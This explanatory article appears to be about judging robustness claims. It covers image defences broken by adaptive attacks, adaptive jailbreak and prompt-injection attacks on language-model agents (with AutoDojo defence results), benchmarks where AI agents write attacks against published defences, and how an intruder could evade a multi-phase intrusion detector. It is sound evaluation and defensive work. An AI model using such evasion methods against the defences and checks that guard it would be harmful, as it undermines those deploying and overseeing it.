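| Defence | Test pictures | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves pictures towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
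| Transformations such as rebuilding a picture from clean patches | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and 0.67 gives the same row. In the developers' own tests, adversarial examples from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%, which was a warning sign. The encoding made the model easier to fool than adversarial training alone, which gave about 50% accuracy at the same budget, probably because the developers had trained the encoded model against an attack that was too weak.

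The developers of random resizing tested it against a small set of fixed patterns and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Averaging over random draws was enough to defeat the defence.

Developers responded by testing more defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The group then examined 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although almost all the papers had included an adaptive attack. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The group's attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known tools. In 12 cases the developers acknowledged that the attack worked, and in the other they didn't reply.

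The 13 defences aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose them to illustrate different ideas. Even if they were, the result would be compatible with up to 21% of such defences withstanding attack, by the formula used for a run of failed field tests. Disproving a claim also doesn't show that the underlying idea is worthless, although most of the 13 gave no extra robustness.

Readers should weigh developers' own tests in light of this record. Suppose one published defence in five works, every working defence passes its developers' tests, and 70% of the others also pass. A defence that has passed then has only a 26% chance of working. If an independent team that would break nine in ten ineffective defences tries to break it and fails, the chance rises to 78%. Such checks are much easier when the code and trained model are published. For an earlier review, researchers spent five times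 as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

### Language models

In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. The 2026 conference version is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. An image test limits how much the attacker may change an image that has a known correct label, whereas an attacker may send a language model any text. Researchers also disagree about which of the model's answers count as harmful, and they often use another language model to decide.

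A defence can look perfect when its output filter uses the same model that judges whether attacks succeed. Suppose an attack produces 100 harmful answers and the model flags 60 of them. The filter blocks those 60, and the judge doesn't flag the other 40, so the reported success rate is 0% when it should be 40%. Companies also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat last year's test on the same system.

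Adaptive attacks have also broken defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used them to get past defences against jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules) and prompt injection.

*AutoDojo* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive prompt injections and counts the honest tasks that a protected agent still completes. The table shows some of its results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without a defence, the model completed 46.7% of honest tasks.

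| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 6.6% | 14.8% | 25.0% |
| ProtectAI | 8.2% | 19.1% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 3.6% | 7.7% | 18.3% |

Adaptive attacks roughly doubled the success rates, but the loss of legitimate work is arguably worse. With ProtectAI the agent did almost nothing, which made it easy to protect. Another defence, ROPE, resisted both kinds of attack without a large loss of legitimate work, so it is a good candidate for an independent team to attack next.

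### AI agents that attack defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. AI agents that read a defence's code and write an attack for it are a direct test of that view. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. The agent gets the code and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures within the usual limit on how much each may change. It breaks a defence if the defended model's accuracy on the altered pictures falls below half its ordinary level.

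In the March 2025 preprint, the agent that did best on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 to run in the form an attack needs, obtained gradients for 22, and made a single-step attack work on 13. Most of its failures therefore came before it had properly begun searching for adversarial examples. Agents broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

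The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives higher scores:

| Attacker | Published defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest group of agents combined | 37% | 87% |

No 2026 scores seem to have appeared, and these models are now old, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. The figures also don't show how many of the defences work. A defence could count as unbroken even if its accuracy fell from a claimed 85% to 50%, and the benchmark's creators may have run some defences with poor settings.

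*Claudini* (2026) reports faster progress on language models. Agents with access to more than 30 earlier methods devised attacks that beat the published ones on its tests. The paper argues that any new defence should at least survive such agents. That seems reasonable, since a run on the image benchmark cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. But an agent with a 37% success rate is an easy test, so people should still try to break any defence that survives it. Rando and colleagues note that human experts had found many of the best attacks on language models.

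### A claim that leaves out adaptive attackers

A narrow claim can still be useful if the developers state its limits. *DEEPCHRONOS* (Burkow, Agiollo and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for network intrusions that happen in several phases, such as scanning, breaking in and stealing data. A neural network judges whether each connection looks malicious, and a set of rules checks whether the suspected phase could follow the ones already seen. The paper states that it does not cover attackers who know the system and delay, reorder or skip phases to evade it.

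On one public dataset, adding the rules raised the average score across the classes (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) from 0.880 to 0.944. The standard deviations over five training runs each were 0.015 and 0.024, so the gain is about five times its standard error and probably not due to chance in training. The share of harmless connections flagged as attacks fell from 0.18% to 0.03%. These results are good evidence that the rules help on attacks like the recorded ones, but weaker evidence about other networks, because the training and test data came from the same recordings.

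The detector also never predicted a phase before the one that phase depends on. The rules forbid such predictions, so this result follows from the design and is not evidence of how well the system recognises real attacks.

The system keeps a separate history for the addresses involved in an attack, and by default it raises an alarm only after two different phases appear in one history. An intruder who knew this could scan from one address and break in from another, which might leave one phase in each history and raise no alarm. Under the strict version of the rules, the system also can't recognise a second phase if it missed the first. The researchers did study missed steps, but an intruder can choose which step to hide.

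None of this contradicts the paper's claim. The detector may well help an operator who mostly faces intruders using standard tools, and field evidence suggests that many attackers don't optimise against a particular model. But a statement such as "detects 99% of multi-step attacks" needs the qualification "by attackers who make no effort to avoid it".

### One claim, line by line

Suppose a vendor offers the toll operator a filter that cleans each picture before classification. The brochure, like all the results below, is invented. It contains four lines:

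1. "Stops 95% of adversarial attacks."
2. "Tested on 200 lorry pictures with PGD at 8/255."
3. "Random processing makes gradient attacks impossible."
4. "98.8% accuracy on ordinary traffic, against 99.0% without the filter."

The 95% in the first line means that the classifier still labelled 190 of the 200 altered pictures correctly, with a sampling margin of about 3 points. But the "adversarial attacks" were only one attack, using one kind of change.

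The second line leaves out what the attacker knew. The vendor explains that it ran PGD on the classifier alone and then passed the resulting pictures through the filter, so the 95% applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the filter.

The third line suggests masked gradients. The operator's tester first repeats the vendor's attack with a budget of 128/255, and 71% of the pictures still get the right label. A working attack would reduce accuracy to guessing at that budget, so this one must be failing. The tester then tries stronger attacks at 8/255:

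| Attack | Pictures still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone, as the vendor ran it | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| PGD through the filter, one random draw per step | 164 (82%) |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 120 (60%) |
| PGD through the filter, averaged over 30 draws | 58 (29%) |
| All of these, counting the worst result for each picture | 50 (25%) |

Square Attack beats the second attack despite using less information, which is a sign of masking. Averaging over draws confirms this. Without the filter, the strongest attack leaves 2% of pictures correctly labelled, so the filter helps, but far less than the vendor claimed.

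The small loss in the fourth line, 0.2 points, means 80 more wrong bills a day at 40,000 vehicles a day. The true loss is uncertain. If the vendor used separate samples of 1,000 pictures, it could be as large as 1.1 points, or 440 more wrong bills a day.

The operator can conclude that an attacker who knows the filter and can change every pixel by up to 8/255 succeeds on at least about 75% of such pictures, give or take 6 percentage points for sampling error. A better attack might succeed on more. Nobody has tested a lorry with a painted panel, which is what a haulier would use, so the operator still does not know how well the filter resists the attack that matters most.

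### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Providers have to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples and data poisoning. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy, a standard attack or a perturbation budget, so providers have to justify their choices based on the system's risks.

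These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

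NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations evaluate and document the security and resilience of their systems. Its taxonomy of attacks describes defences and their weaknesses, but neither document sets a score that a system must reach.

ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 around the start of 2026. It sets baseline security requirements for AI systems, including security testing before release and before deployment. A developer who skips the tests does not comply, but the standard sets no minimum robust accuracy. Following it would create a legal presumption of meeting Article 15 of the EU AI Act only if the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose.

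ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025, so anyone relying on it should check whether ISO has since published the final text. It offers guidance rather than requirements, so a vendor who claims to follow it still has to show which attacks the system withstood.
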